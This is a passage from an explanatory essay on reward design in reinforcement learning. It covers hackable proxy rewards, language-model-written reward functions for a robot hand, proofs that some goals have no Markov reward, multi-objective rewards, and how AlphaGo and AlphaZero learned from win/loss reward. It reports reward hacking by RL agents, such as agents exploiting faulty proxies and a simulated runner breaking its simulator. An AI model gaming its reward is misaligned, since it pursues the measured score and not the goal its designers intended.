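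A proxy that ignores differences between the rooms can also be harmless or harmful, depending on the rooms' true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom more than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

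These safe cases assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning only the attic, on half the days, has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy that chooses actions with some probability is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions ranks them all equal. Networks in reinforcement learning usually choose actions this way.

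Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would move from one to the other. They also cite an experimental study in which Pan and colleagues wrote faulty proxies for nine settings and trained agents on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the nine.

### Reward functions written by language models

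Writing and revising a reward function is slow, so some researchers have given the work to language models. One system, Eureka, used GPT-4 to write reward functions that outperformed human-written ones on several simulated tasks. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended Eureka to a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors, which had to rotate an object in its fingers without resting it on the palm.

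A language model received the simulator's code and a description of the task and wrote four reward functions. The researchers trained a policy on each one for 150 million simulated steps, and a program counted how many target rotations the policy completed in a row. The language model then received the best function with its results and wrote four more, for five rounds in all. The researchers trained new policies on the best functions for 8 billion steps.

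A carefully tuned human reward function with 66 variables and 111 lines of code produced 4.92 full rotations per episode at best. The best one by Gemini 1.5 Flash produced 5.48 with seven variables and 24 lines, though its episodes in simulation were shorter, at about 24 seconds against 27. The other four models also beat the human figure. Field and colleagues then trained a second policy to copy the first using only touch and joint positions, and it ran on a real hand without further tuning.

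People still did much of the design. They chose the wording of the task after finding that simpler descriptions were unclear and more detailed ones introduced human biases. They also planned the sequence of target angles and supplied a bonus for success and a penalty for failure. When the five language models could not adjust the sizes of the bonus and penalty, none produced a reward function that solved the task. When they could adjust them but had no explicit list of the simulator's variables, three still failed. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may need less help.

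The researchers also chose the measure of success, which was the number of completed rotations. This count served as the true reward, and the language model wrote the hints. Knox lists this arrangement among the safe forms of shaping, because an outer search evaluates the hints by a measure that doesn't include them. It could have prevented the circling in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment, since a count of arrivals would have been zero. If the same search were applied to CoastRunners with the game's score as the measure of success, it would favour whichever reward function got the boat to the lagoon soonest.

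### Whether testing is enough

An engineer could answer that all of these failures are bugs, and that people can find bugs by testing in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. The bicycle example supports this. Randløv and Alstrøm noticed the circles, and their program did learn to balance and reach the goal. Some twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to teach a simulated bicycle the same task without any shaping. A suitable reward evidently exists for this task, so the circles are not evidence that reward cannot express it.

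Testing depends on someone recognising the wrong behaviour without help from the return, which was high for both the bicycle and the boat. A boat going round in flames is easy to recognise, but rare failures take more testing to find. If a car crashes on one crossing in eleven, twenty test crossings have an 85% chance of including at least one crash. To be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 crossings without a crash. Testers judge the behaviour by their own idea of the task, and each revision of the reward function adds a little more of that idea to it.

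Most designers also revise their reward functions by trial and error. Knox and his colleagues asked researchers how they had designed the reward functions in eight of the driving papers, and all had used trial and error. So had 92% of the 24 experienced practitioners in a survey. But a designer who keeps adjusting the reward until one algorithm behaves well may be fitting it to that algorithm. In Knox's experiments, where an agent had to find food and water in a small simulated world, the reward function that worked best with one algorithm or setting could be inferior with another.

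A better learner can expose a fault that earlier tests missed. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed as training continued. They also mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that many researchers had used for years. In 2021, an agent trained by Zhang and colleagues began to turn cartwheels and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

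## A two-state task: behaviour that no reward function of the usual kind expresses

The bicycle rode in circles because its designers had picked a bad reward when a better one was available. But researchers have proved that for some goals, including some very simple ones, no reward function of the usual kind makes only the wanted behaviour score best. The usual kind is a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current state and action but not on anything that happened earlier. The proofs are only about what a reward can express, so they hold even for a learner that always finds the highest-scoring policy.

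### A reward as long as the policy

For any single *deterministic* policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a reward function that makes it the best policy. The designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), and each departure from it at time t reduces the return by γᵗ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use nearly the same reward, with −1 in place of 0, to show that the reward hypothesis is true if a goal is defined as a deterministic policy.

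Writing down this reward takes as many bits as writing down the policy, because the reward has to specify the right action in every state. If the robot vacuum cleaner has 1,000 possible states and four actions, that takes two bits per state, or 2,000 bits. A designer who could do that could install the policy directly and skip the training. Rewards are useful when the rule is much shorter than a description of the behaviour, as with +1 for a patch of dirt, and the proof that some reward exists doesn't show that a short one does.

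The proof also covers only goals that pick out one policy. People often accept several ways of doing a job, and a reward function of the usual kind cannot always express that.

### Always go the same way

Suppose a robot drives round a circuit with two junctions, A and B. At each junction it can go left or right, and either branch takes it to the other junction. The four deterministic policies are LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the turn at A and the second the turn at B. The owner wants the robot to turn the same way at both junctions and doesn't mind which way, so only LL and RR are acceptable.

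*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-state task like this to prove that some goals have no Markov reward. In that version, the agent must take opposite actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the labels at one junction swapped.

A Markov reward for the circuit consists of four numbers, a_L and a_R for the turns at A, and b_L and b_R for the turns at B. A robot that starts at A collects one reward at each junction in turn, so the return of LR, for example, is

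V(LR) = (a_L + γb_R)/(1 − γ²)

The other three returns have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

because each side contains each of the four numbers once. If LL and RR both have the highest possible return, V\*, then LR and RL also add up to 2V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, so both must equal it. Any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal as well.

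The owner might instead ask only that LL and RR both score higher than LR and RL, without requiring LL and RR to score the same. The equation rules this out too, since two larger numbers can't have the same sum as two smaller ones.

The result doesn't depend on the layout of the circuit. In any environment where the robot visits both states, if LL and RR are both optimal, then left and right are both best actions in each state, so a policy that mixes them is optimal too. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions doesn't help either.

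The obstacle is that the reward at B can't depend on what the robot did at A. If the state includes the robot's last turn, the designer can use a one-line rule that still gives a single number as the reward, 1 for repeating that turn and 0 for changing it. LL and RR then receive 1 at every step after the first, for a return of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ is 0.9, while LR and RL have a return of 0.

This task is far simpler than a backflip, for which a reward does exist, so complexity isn't what makes a goal impossible to express as a reward. Adding past turns to the state solves the problem, but remembering one turn doubles the number of states, and remembering ten multiplies it by 1,024. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying rewards without memory. A designer can often avoid the growth by recording only what matters to the task. Toro Icarte and other researchers do this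 with *reward machines*, small automata that track which stage of a task the agent has reached.

### Finding a reward where one exists

Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, as on the circuit. The second ranks policies from better to worse, possibly with ties or gaps. The third ranks *trajectories*, records of the states and actions in a run. For example, an owner might want the robot to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within twenty. Rankings matter because naming only the best policy leaves the others unranked. In a grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, "get to the goal as fast as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

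They also wrote an algorithm for each kind that finds a suitable reward if there is one. For every relevant policy, the algorithm calculates how often the agent should expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard technique, finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin.

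For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because one can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, and every such route from an unacceptable policy to the best one passes through a policy on the algorithm's list. On the circuit, the list consists of LR and RL. The widest possible margin is zero, so the algorithm stops without finding a reward function.

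The method is fast, but it requires complete knowledge of the environment. Abel and colleagues show why this matters using two environments, each with the same two places, A and B. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other place. In the second, the effects are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. This keeps the agent in A in the first environment and in B in the second, so a reward that depends only on where the agent is can't work in both. Rewarding the actions themselves would work in both, but the reward would again spell out the policy.

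"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and running the algorithm on 200 sets at a time. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

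This follows from the argument about mixtures. Four states and three actions allow 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. If exactly two are acceptable and the agent visits every state, a reward function can make only those two optimal only if they differ in a single state, because otherwise their mixtures would be optimal too. For any given policy, 8 of the 80 others, or 10%, differ from it in a single state. But random sets are a poor guide to what people want from a machine, because a person who accepts two policies usually accepts both for the same reason.

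Markov rewards could express more sets of acceptable policies when those policies only had to earn higher returns than the rest, and not equal returns. Suppose the owner of the robot on the circuit objects only to RR. No Markov reward gives the other three policies equal returns and RR a lower one. But if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 for every left turn gives LL a return of 10, LR about 5.3, RL about 4.7 and RR 0.

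In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid in which 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues treated two very cautious policies as acceptable, both of which never step towards the fire and rely on slipping to get past it. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them when trained on the reward produced by the linear program. With the ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and ended up with slightly different behaviour. The researchers had expected the faster learning because the designed reward already contained so much information about the answer.

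### A limit on risk

Memory solves the circuit problem, but some goals need more than memory. Suppose an animal can either go out, which brings 1 unit of food and 1 unit of risk, or stay in, which brings neither. It should get as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 0.5. If it goes out with probability p, it gets p units of food and p units of risk on average, so the best policy is to go out half the time.

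Now suppose its reward is the food minus w times the risk, for some fixed weight w. The average reward is p(1 − w). If w is less than 1, the best policy is to go out always, and if w is more than 1, the best policy is to stay in always. If w is 1, every value of p is equally good. No fixed weight makes going out half the time the only best policy, and no other reward for the two actions does either. If the reward is x for going out and y for staying in, the average px + (1 − p)y is either highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or the same for every p.

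Defenders of scalar reward can reply that the state should include the risk so far. In the simplest version, the animal remembers whether it went out on the previous step. It earns 1 for going out after staying in, −1 for going out twice in a row, and 0 for staying in. The best policy is then to go out every other step, which brings exactly 0.5 units of food and risk per step.

This is a good reply for an animal that makes the choice many times, but it changes the goal. The original limit applied to the *expected* risk, averaged over everything that might happen, whereas the new reward limits the risk the animal actually runs over its life. The difference matters when the animal chooses only once. Tossing a coin has an expected risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, and there is no history to remember. However the two outcomes are scored, the coin toss is worth the average of their scores,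 which can't be higher than both. Yet under the limit, tossing a coin is better than going out for certain, which is forbidden, and better than staying in, which brings no food.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues describe exactly which goals the reward hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over *histories*, an agent's possible sequences of observations and actions. An owner might prefer a certainty of a fairly clean floor to a 90% chance of a spotless floor and a 10% chance of a dead battery. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The discount factor in their theorem may vary with what has just happened. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

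*Completeness* requires that, for any two distributions, either one is better under the goal or both are equally good. Someone who rejects it holds that some outcomes can't be compared, as philosophers have suggested of justice and mercy. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the banana if it comes with a small coin, but a person who can't compare two careers may still be unable to choose when one offers a small pay rise.

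*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Without it, preferences can go round in a circle, which Bowling and colleagues regard as incoherent. People's choices are often inconsistent, but Bowling and colleagues attribute this to how people pursue goals rather than to the goals themselves.

*Independence* requires that if A is preferred to B, replacing part of each with the same chance of a third outcome C does not change the preference. The risk limit breaks this axiom. Staying in is better than always going out, which is forbidden. But if half of each is replaced with staying in, the first option is still staying in, with no food, while the second becomes going out half the time, which is allowed and brings food, so the preference reverses.

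*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The risk limit violates this too. Let A be going out half the time, B staying in, and C always going out. Any chance of C, however small, pushes the expected risk above 0.5 and makes the lottery worse than B. With no chance of C, the lottery is simply A, which is better than B, so no lottery is exactly as good as B. Goals with absolute priorities, such as "safety first, and food only to break ties", violate continuity in the same way.

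If a goal satisfies these four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives every history h a number u(h), its *utility*, such that a higher expected utility always means a better distribution. The designer can then define a scalar reward for each step as the change in the history's utility. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, much as the bonuses for the bicycle telescoped. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that has happened so far.

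The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Bowling and colleagues call it *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. Together with the other four, this gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the Markov reward for the step.

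The circuit violates the fifth axiom. Let d be the value of turning left at B minus the value of turning right there. If the robot went left at A, the owner prefers left at B, so γ(t) · d must be positive. If it went right at A, the owner prefers right at B, so another factor times the same d must be negative. Neither factor can be negative, so no d satisfies both conditions. Rejecting this axiom means saying that the past can affect which future is better.

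Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that, even in the positive result, a plain sum of rewards is enough only under a stronger axiom. Otherwise the agent also needs the factor γ(t) as a second signal at each step. The designer can multiply the rewards by these factors in advance, but each reward then depends on earlier steps.

### Several rewards instead of one

Silver and colleagues wrote in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations leave out much of what people and animals want. They proposed giving the agent a *vector* reward, with a separate number for each objective.

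Suppose a delivery robot has three policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the third. An owner who judges a policy by its weaker score would choose the third.

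Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. If a goal ranks policies by their returns on several rewards, and some Markov reward reproduces the whole ranking, then a weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. This is because a policy's return under any Markov reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If the rewards measure speed and safety, for example, and the ranking treats policies with equal speed and equal safety as equal, the only linear functions that fit it are weighted sums of the two. Markov rewards therefore cannot reproduce rankings that judge a policy by its weakest score, count how many targets it meets, maximise one score subject to a minimum on another, or give one objective absolute priority, except in special cases where the objectives don't really conflict.

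A single number can still be enough for the delivery robot, depending on what the owner wants. If every trip should be reasonably fast and reasonably safe, the robot can keep both running totals in its state and receive the lower one as its reward when the trip ends. The three policies then earn 0, 0 and 4. But if the owner looks only at averages over many trips, the robot can toss a coin between the first two policies and average 5 on each objective. The coin toss is then better than both policies it chooses between, as it was for the foraging animal, and no expected score can rank it above both.

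Two rewards with limits can express the circuit task without memory. The first reward is +1 for going left at A and −1 for going left at B, the second has the signs reversed, and each must average at least 0 over a full lap. LL and RR meet both requirements, while LR and RL each fail one. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every junction also passes, so this works only for deterministic policies. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that rewards with limits can express every set of acceptable policies that a single Markov reward can, and some that it can't.

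Silver and colleagues had dismissed methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases that would not generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that one reward is the special case, since a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one. They are right about the mathematics, but Silver and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that maximising some scalar reward produces intelligence, not that a scalar reward can express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues themselves accept that maximising a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation.

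Their biological evidence has a similar gap. They describe how an animal regulates its salt intake using taste, signals from the gut and sensors of blood concentration, and how food becomes more valuable to it when it is hungry. Pain requires an immediate response, while an animal can put off eating for hours. But a designer can use one reward function to reward a robot more for docking when its battery is low, because the battery charge is part of the state.

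Silviu Pitis and colleagues showed in 2022 that different time scales do cause a problem if each objective has its own discount factor. With factors of 0.5 for pain and 0.9 for hunger, the two might count equally at the start, but ten steps later they count for about 0.001 and 0.35. The best trade-off then depends on how much time has passed, and a reward can reflect this only if the state includes a clock.

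The practical case for separate rewards is stronger. An agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can report which one it gave up for the other, and it can change its behaviour almost at once if its owner changes the weights, whereas an agent trained only on their sum has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could recognise that it doesn't know the right trade-off and ask a person or shut down. They add that the engineers who build such a system are often the wrong people to fix its trade-offs in advance. They think it is more practical to design separate objectives into a system than to train it on one number, though a system trained that way might develop them internally, as evolution produced animals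 with many drives.

### The argument from evolution

Abel and other researchers later listed the reward hypothesis as the third dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They ask the field to notice what the hypothesis excludes, not to abandon it. Anyone who accepts it can encode only goals whose outcomes are all comparable and whose values all fit on a common scale.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have goals outside these bounds. They accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem but dispute whether organisms satisfy its axioms. They concede that having many drives does not by itself rule out scalar reward, since a fixed formula can combine the drives and the state can include whatever changes their importance.

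Their first objection is to completeness. An organism's ultimate goal is to persist long enough to reproduce, and evolution keeps producing new ways to do this, with no ranking among them. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and neither is better at it on any common scale. But this doesn't show that a grasshopper faces outcomes it can't compare. The objection works only if evolution itself counts as having goals, which is a much stronger claim.

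Hamidi and Deacon's second objection is to independence. Their example is a forager with a risk budget, like the animal above. They treat a drive as a minimum to satisfy rather than an amount to maximise, because temperature, acidity and other bodily quantities have lethal limits. Such a goal may require random behaviour, such as foraging half the time, whereas maximising a scalar reward never does.

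But a lethal limit applies to the animal's actual temperature, not to an average over its possible lives. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected score is the probability of survival, which satisfies the first four axioms. The objection therefore needs evidence that animals limit their *expected* risk, which the existence of lethal limits doesn't provide. Hamidi and Deacon also cite simulations in which agents made of several competing learners did better in changing environments than agents with one scalar reward. Those results concern how well an agent learns, not whether a suitable reward exists.

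### What memory can and can't repair

Reward functions of the usual kind can express some attitudes to risk but not others. Most people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists explain this by saying that people maximise the expected value of a curved function of the total, such as its square root. With the square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

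Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and a second reward ranks every conceivable trajectory as the first does, then its returns equal the first reward's returns multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. They can't be the square root of the first reward's returns, because with a square root, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned. Some environments do have a suitable Markov reward, but the designer has to know the environment in detail to write it.

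An agent that keeps its running total in the state doesn't have this problem. Without discounting, the designer can set each reward to the increase in the square root of the total, so going from 0 to 4 gives a reward of 2 and going from 4 to 9 gives a reward of 1. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that a scalar reward can represent this kind of risk aversion, provided the agent has a memory.

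Penalising variance, by contrast, can require the agent to remember what it has already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus three times the variance. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Adding 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 always makes the total 1, which scores 1, so the best policy has to remember the first number. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by including the first number in the state.

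This makes the right policy available, but the goal as a whole also breaks the independence axiom. A guaranteed total of 2 scores 2 and a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, but an even chance of either scores 0.75, which is worse than both. The expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its two outcomes, so no scalar reward can reproduce this ranking, however much the agent remembers. The same is true of limits on expected risk and of goals with absolute priorities.

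These rankings matter in practice because training seldom finds the best policy. This is why Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Reinforcement learning is still possible without scalar reward in such cases, since researchers have built learning algorithms for limits, priorities and several kinds of risk aversion.

Another limit concerns goals that depend on what the agent could do, and not only on what it does. Skalse and Abate call these goals *modal*. One example is "always be able to get back to the start". A robot vacuum cleaner that starts at its dock satisfies this if it never drops down a step that it can't climb, whether or not it ever goes back. If the designer knows the flat, an ordinary reward is enough, such as −1 for entering any place from which the robot can't reach the dock. But no single Markov reward expresses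 the goal in every flat. Letting the reward also depend on the robot's past may not help, because the robot may have seen nothing to show that the next step is too high. Calculating the reward requires a map of the flat, which the designer has when training the robot in simulation. In a real flat, the robot has to recognise such steps by itself.

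## Go: whether the reward or the machinery around it does the work

In the board game Go, the usual reward expresses the goal exactly. The rules decide who has won, and the program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Learning from this reward is hard because it comes only at the end of the game, after perhaps two hundred moves. Programs still learned to beat the best human players, so Go is a good test of the critics' claim that something other than the reward is responsible for this kind of success.

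### Loosemore's ladder

*Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* (Loosemore, 2016) responds to people who feared that a future AI would stop at nothing to maximise its reward. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also worked on AI safety, thought nobody could build such a system. He accepted that reward can train small circuits, including some in the human brain, but denied that it can govern the behaviour of a whole intelligent system, an idea he called "global" reinforcement learning. He published this argument on 31 October 2016, seven months after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

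One of his arguments is about delay. A student puts up with years of hard work and little money, and eventually gets a good job. The student didn't learn to do this the way a rat learns to press a lever, by happening to press it and getting a pellet. With a decade between the behaviour and the reward, it is also hard to see how a brain could identify which behaviour to strengthen.

Another is about the number of possible actions. Someone in a library is stuck on an equation that needs L'Hôpital's rule, a technique from calculus. They could apply the rule, but they could also get on the table and sing, or drive home for a sandwich. A learner choosing at random would have quintillions of actions to try.

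Loosemore mainly argues that people respond to these problems by adding parts to the basic mechanism until the additions explain everything interesting. He writes that behaviourists did this, adding parts such as a record of past actions that a person occasionally scans to strengthen some of the connections. By the 1960s, after attacks by critics such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, psychologists studied the additions and dropped the reward. Loosemore expected AI researchers to do the same. He added in the comments that some of the machinery is easy to overlook, as when an experimenter simplifies what the learner perceives before training starts.

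Loosemore also forecast how the computing power needed to learn by reward would grow as tasks became more complex. Learning to balance a stick takes an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist's circuit board, and learning to fly a model helicopter takes a PC. Go or Atari games take tens of thousands of Google's processor cores. An artificial rat that could get by in the real world would take more than all the computing power on the planet, and cooking a meal would take all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies. Matching Winnie the Pooh would require turning every molecule in the universe into a computer. Loosemore gave no calculations, and the most extreme examples are jokes, but he was serious that the requirements grow exponentially.

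Some practitioners were nearly as pessimistic. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he estimated that he was right at least 70% of the time. *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient, called "pure" reinforcement learning fundamentally flawed and recommended giving the learner prior knowledge and instruction.

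### A problem or a mechanism

Commenters on Loosemore's essay replied that he was attacking a theory of rats. One of them, Kaj Sotala, cited the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which defines reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to act so as to get as much reward as possible. Any method that solves this problem counts, even if it doesn't try actions at random. Another commenter pointed out that AlphaGo doesn't search through all possible moves, since its networks rule out most of them almost at once.

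Loosemore answered that this was exactly the extra machinery he had described. He asked why, if that machinery could cope with real situations, the last step should be to maximise a single number. He expected that step to throw away whatever subtlety there was in the rest of the system.

Part of this dispute is about what "reinforcement learning" means. If the term covers any method that gets reward, no amount of machinery can count against it, but if it covers only Thorndike's stamping-in of bonds, hardly any modern program uses it. There is also the factual question of how a particular system's behaviour would change if its designers kept the machinery and removed the reward, or did the reverse. We can answer this fairly well for the Go programs, because their designers removed one ingredient after another.

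### AlphaGo: human games first

David Silver, later the first author of *Reward is enough*, led the work on AlphaGo at the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described two kinds of neural network, a *policy network* that proposes moves and a *value network* that evaluates positions.

The researchers first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, which involves no reward. They then improved it with a policy-gradient method, having it play against itself and rewarding it for winning. Finally, they trained the value network to predict who would win such games. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with *tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves on an internal board before choosing a move.

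This version of AlphaGo first learned from human games. After further training by reward, its policy network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only copied people. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search took suggestions from the copying network. The researchers thought this was because people consider a wider variety of good moves, while training by reward concentrates on one. The value network, however, learned better from games played by the reward-trained policy.

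If the story had ended there, Loosemore could have claimed AlphaGo as an example of his machinery.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

A year after his essay, the same group removed the human games from training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and played only against itself. Its single network takes the position s and outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the result, v.

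Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and descends through the tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but the bonus U shrinks as N grows, so it turns to other moves unless Q is high. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for every move that led there.

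The moves that the search tried most often are usually much better than the network's own first choices. The program picks its move in proportion to those counts (raised to a power), which form the search's probabilities, π. When the game is over, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

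The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second, summed over the possible moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ small. An improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better example to copy.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days over 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but added human games and hand-made features, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

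### How a value function deals with delay

The estimate v is a *value function*, which predicts the return from a given state. For Go it approximates the expected result:

v(s) ≈ E[z | s]

If the program wins 60% of games from some position, the value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose one move leads to positions it wins 70% of the time and another to positions it wins 45% of the time. Their values are 0.4 and −0.1, so the program can identify the second move as a mistake without playing the game to the end. Like Skinner's click, the value gives the learner a signal before the reward arrives. The program learns these values from the results of its own games.

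Learning from results alone would be very slow. If one opening move wins 50% of games and another 51%, it takes roughly 40,000 games with each to detect the difference reliably. A network can do better because it generalizes across similar positions. For example, what it learns about a surrounded group of stones in one game also changes its estimate for similar groups in other games.

AlphaGo Zero labels every position in a game with the final result. An older method, *temporal-difference learning*, updates each estimate from the next one, as soon as the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r:

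v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]

Loosemore's example of a student shows how this carries a reward backwards. Suppose the good job is worth 10, the stages before it are applying, enrolling and graduating, and all values start at 0, with α and γ both equal to 1. On the first run, graduating leads to the job, so the value of graduating becomes 10. On the second run, enrolling leads to graduating, so its value also becomes 10, and on the third run the same happens to applying. From then on, a successful application predicts the reward years before the student starts the job.

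But the student would have to go through college three times to learn this. A value function handles delayed rewards well when the learner has many attempts, which Go programs get by playing against themselves. Most people go to college once and rely on what others tell them about it. Loosemore's example is therefore a weak objection to learning from late rewards, but a much stronger objection to learning from reward alone when attempts are few.

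### What the reward contributed

A lot of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from the machinery around the reward. The researchers measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The final program rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network simply played its most probable move, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. In a separate test, replacing the older network design with a newer one added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

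The program also relied on the rules of Go. It could search only because it could work out exactly what the board would look like after any sequence of moves. AlphaGo Zero was also given the legal moves in each position (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2024), and its designers used the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected. At 200 moves per game, three days of training involved around 1.6 trillion simulations. The game results, at one bit each, provided at most 4.9 million bits. Most of the program's information about Go came from working through the consequences of the rules.

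Even so, the reward mattered. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. With the same design, learning from wins and losses produced stronger play than learning from people. The self-taught program also found many standard corner sequences by itself, and later came to prefer some that professionals had not known.

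The reward determines which result the program pursues, but its ability to achieve that result depends on the machinery. If the designers scored every finished game as 0, all values would drift towards 0 and there would be no basis for the search to rank moves. If they scored a loss as +1 and a win as −1, the same network, search and training code would produce an expert at losing.

The same machinery also worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a simplified version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections and used almost the same settings for all three games, with a new network trained for each. Training used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network. AlphaZero overtook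 Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined only 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million.

Stockfish judged positions by features that people had designed and tuned, such as the safety of the king. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had managed to write good rules of this kind for Go, so programs had to learn them. AlphaZero replaced the hand-designed features with training in which the only reward was the result of the game. This counts against Loosemore's view that the clever part of a system makes the reward pointless, because the reward trained the clever part. AlphaZero's search also compares moves by a single number, an approach he expected to fail.

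### Minecraft: reward with a learned simulator

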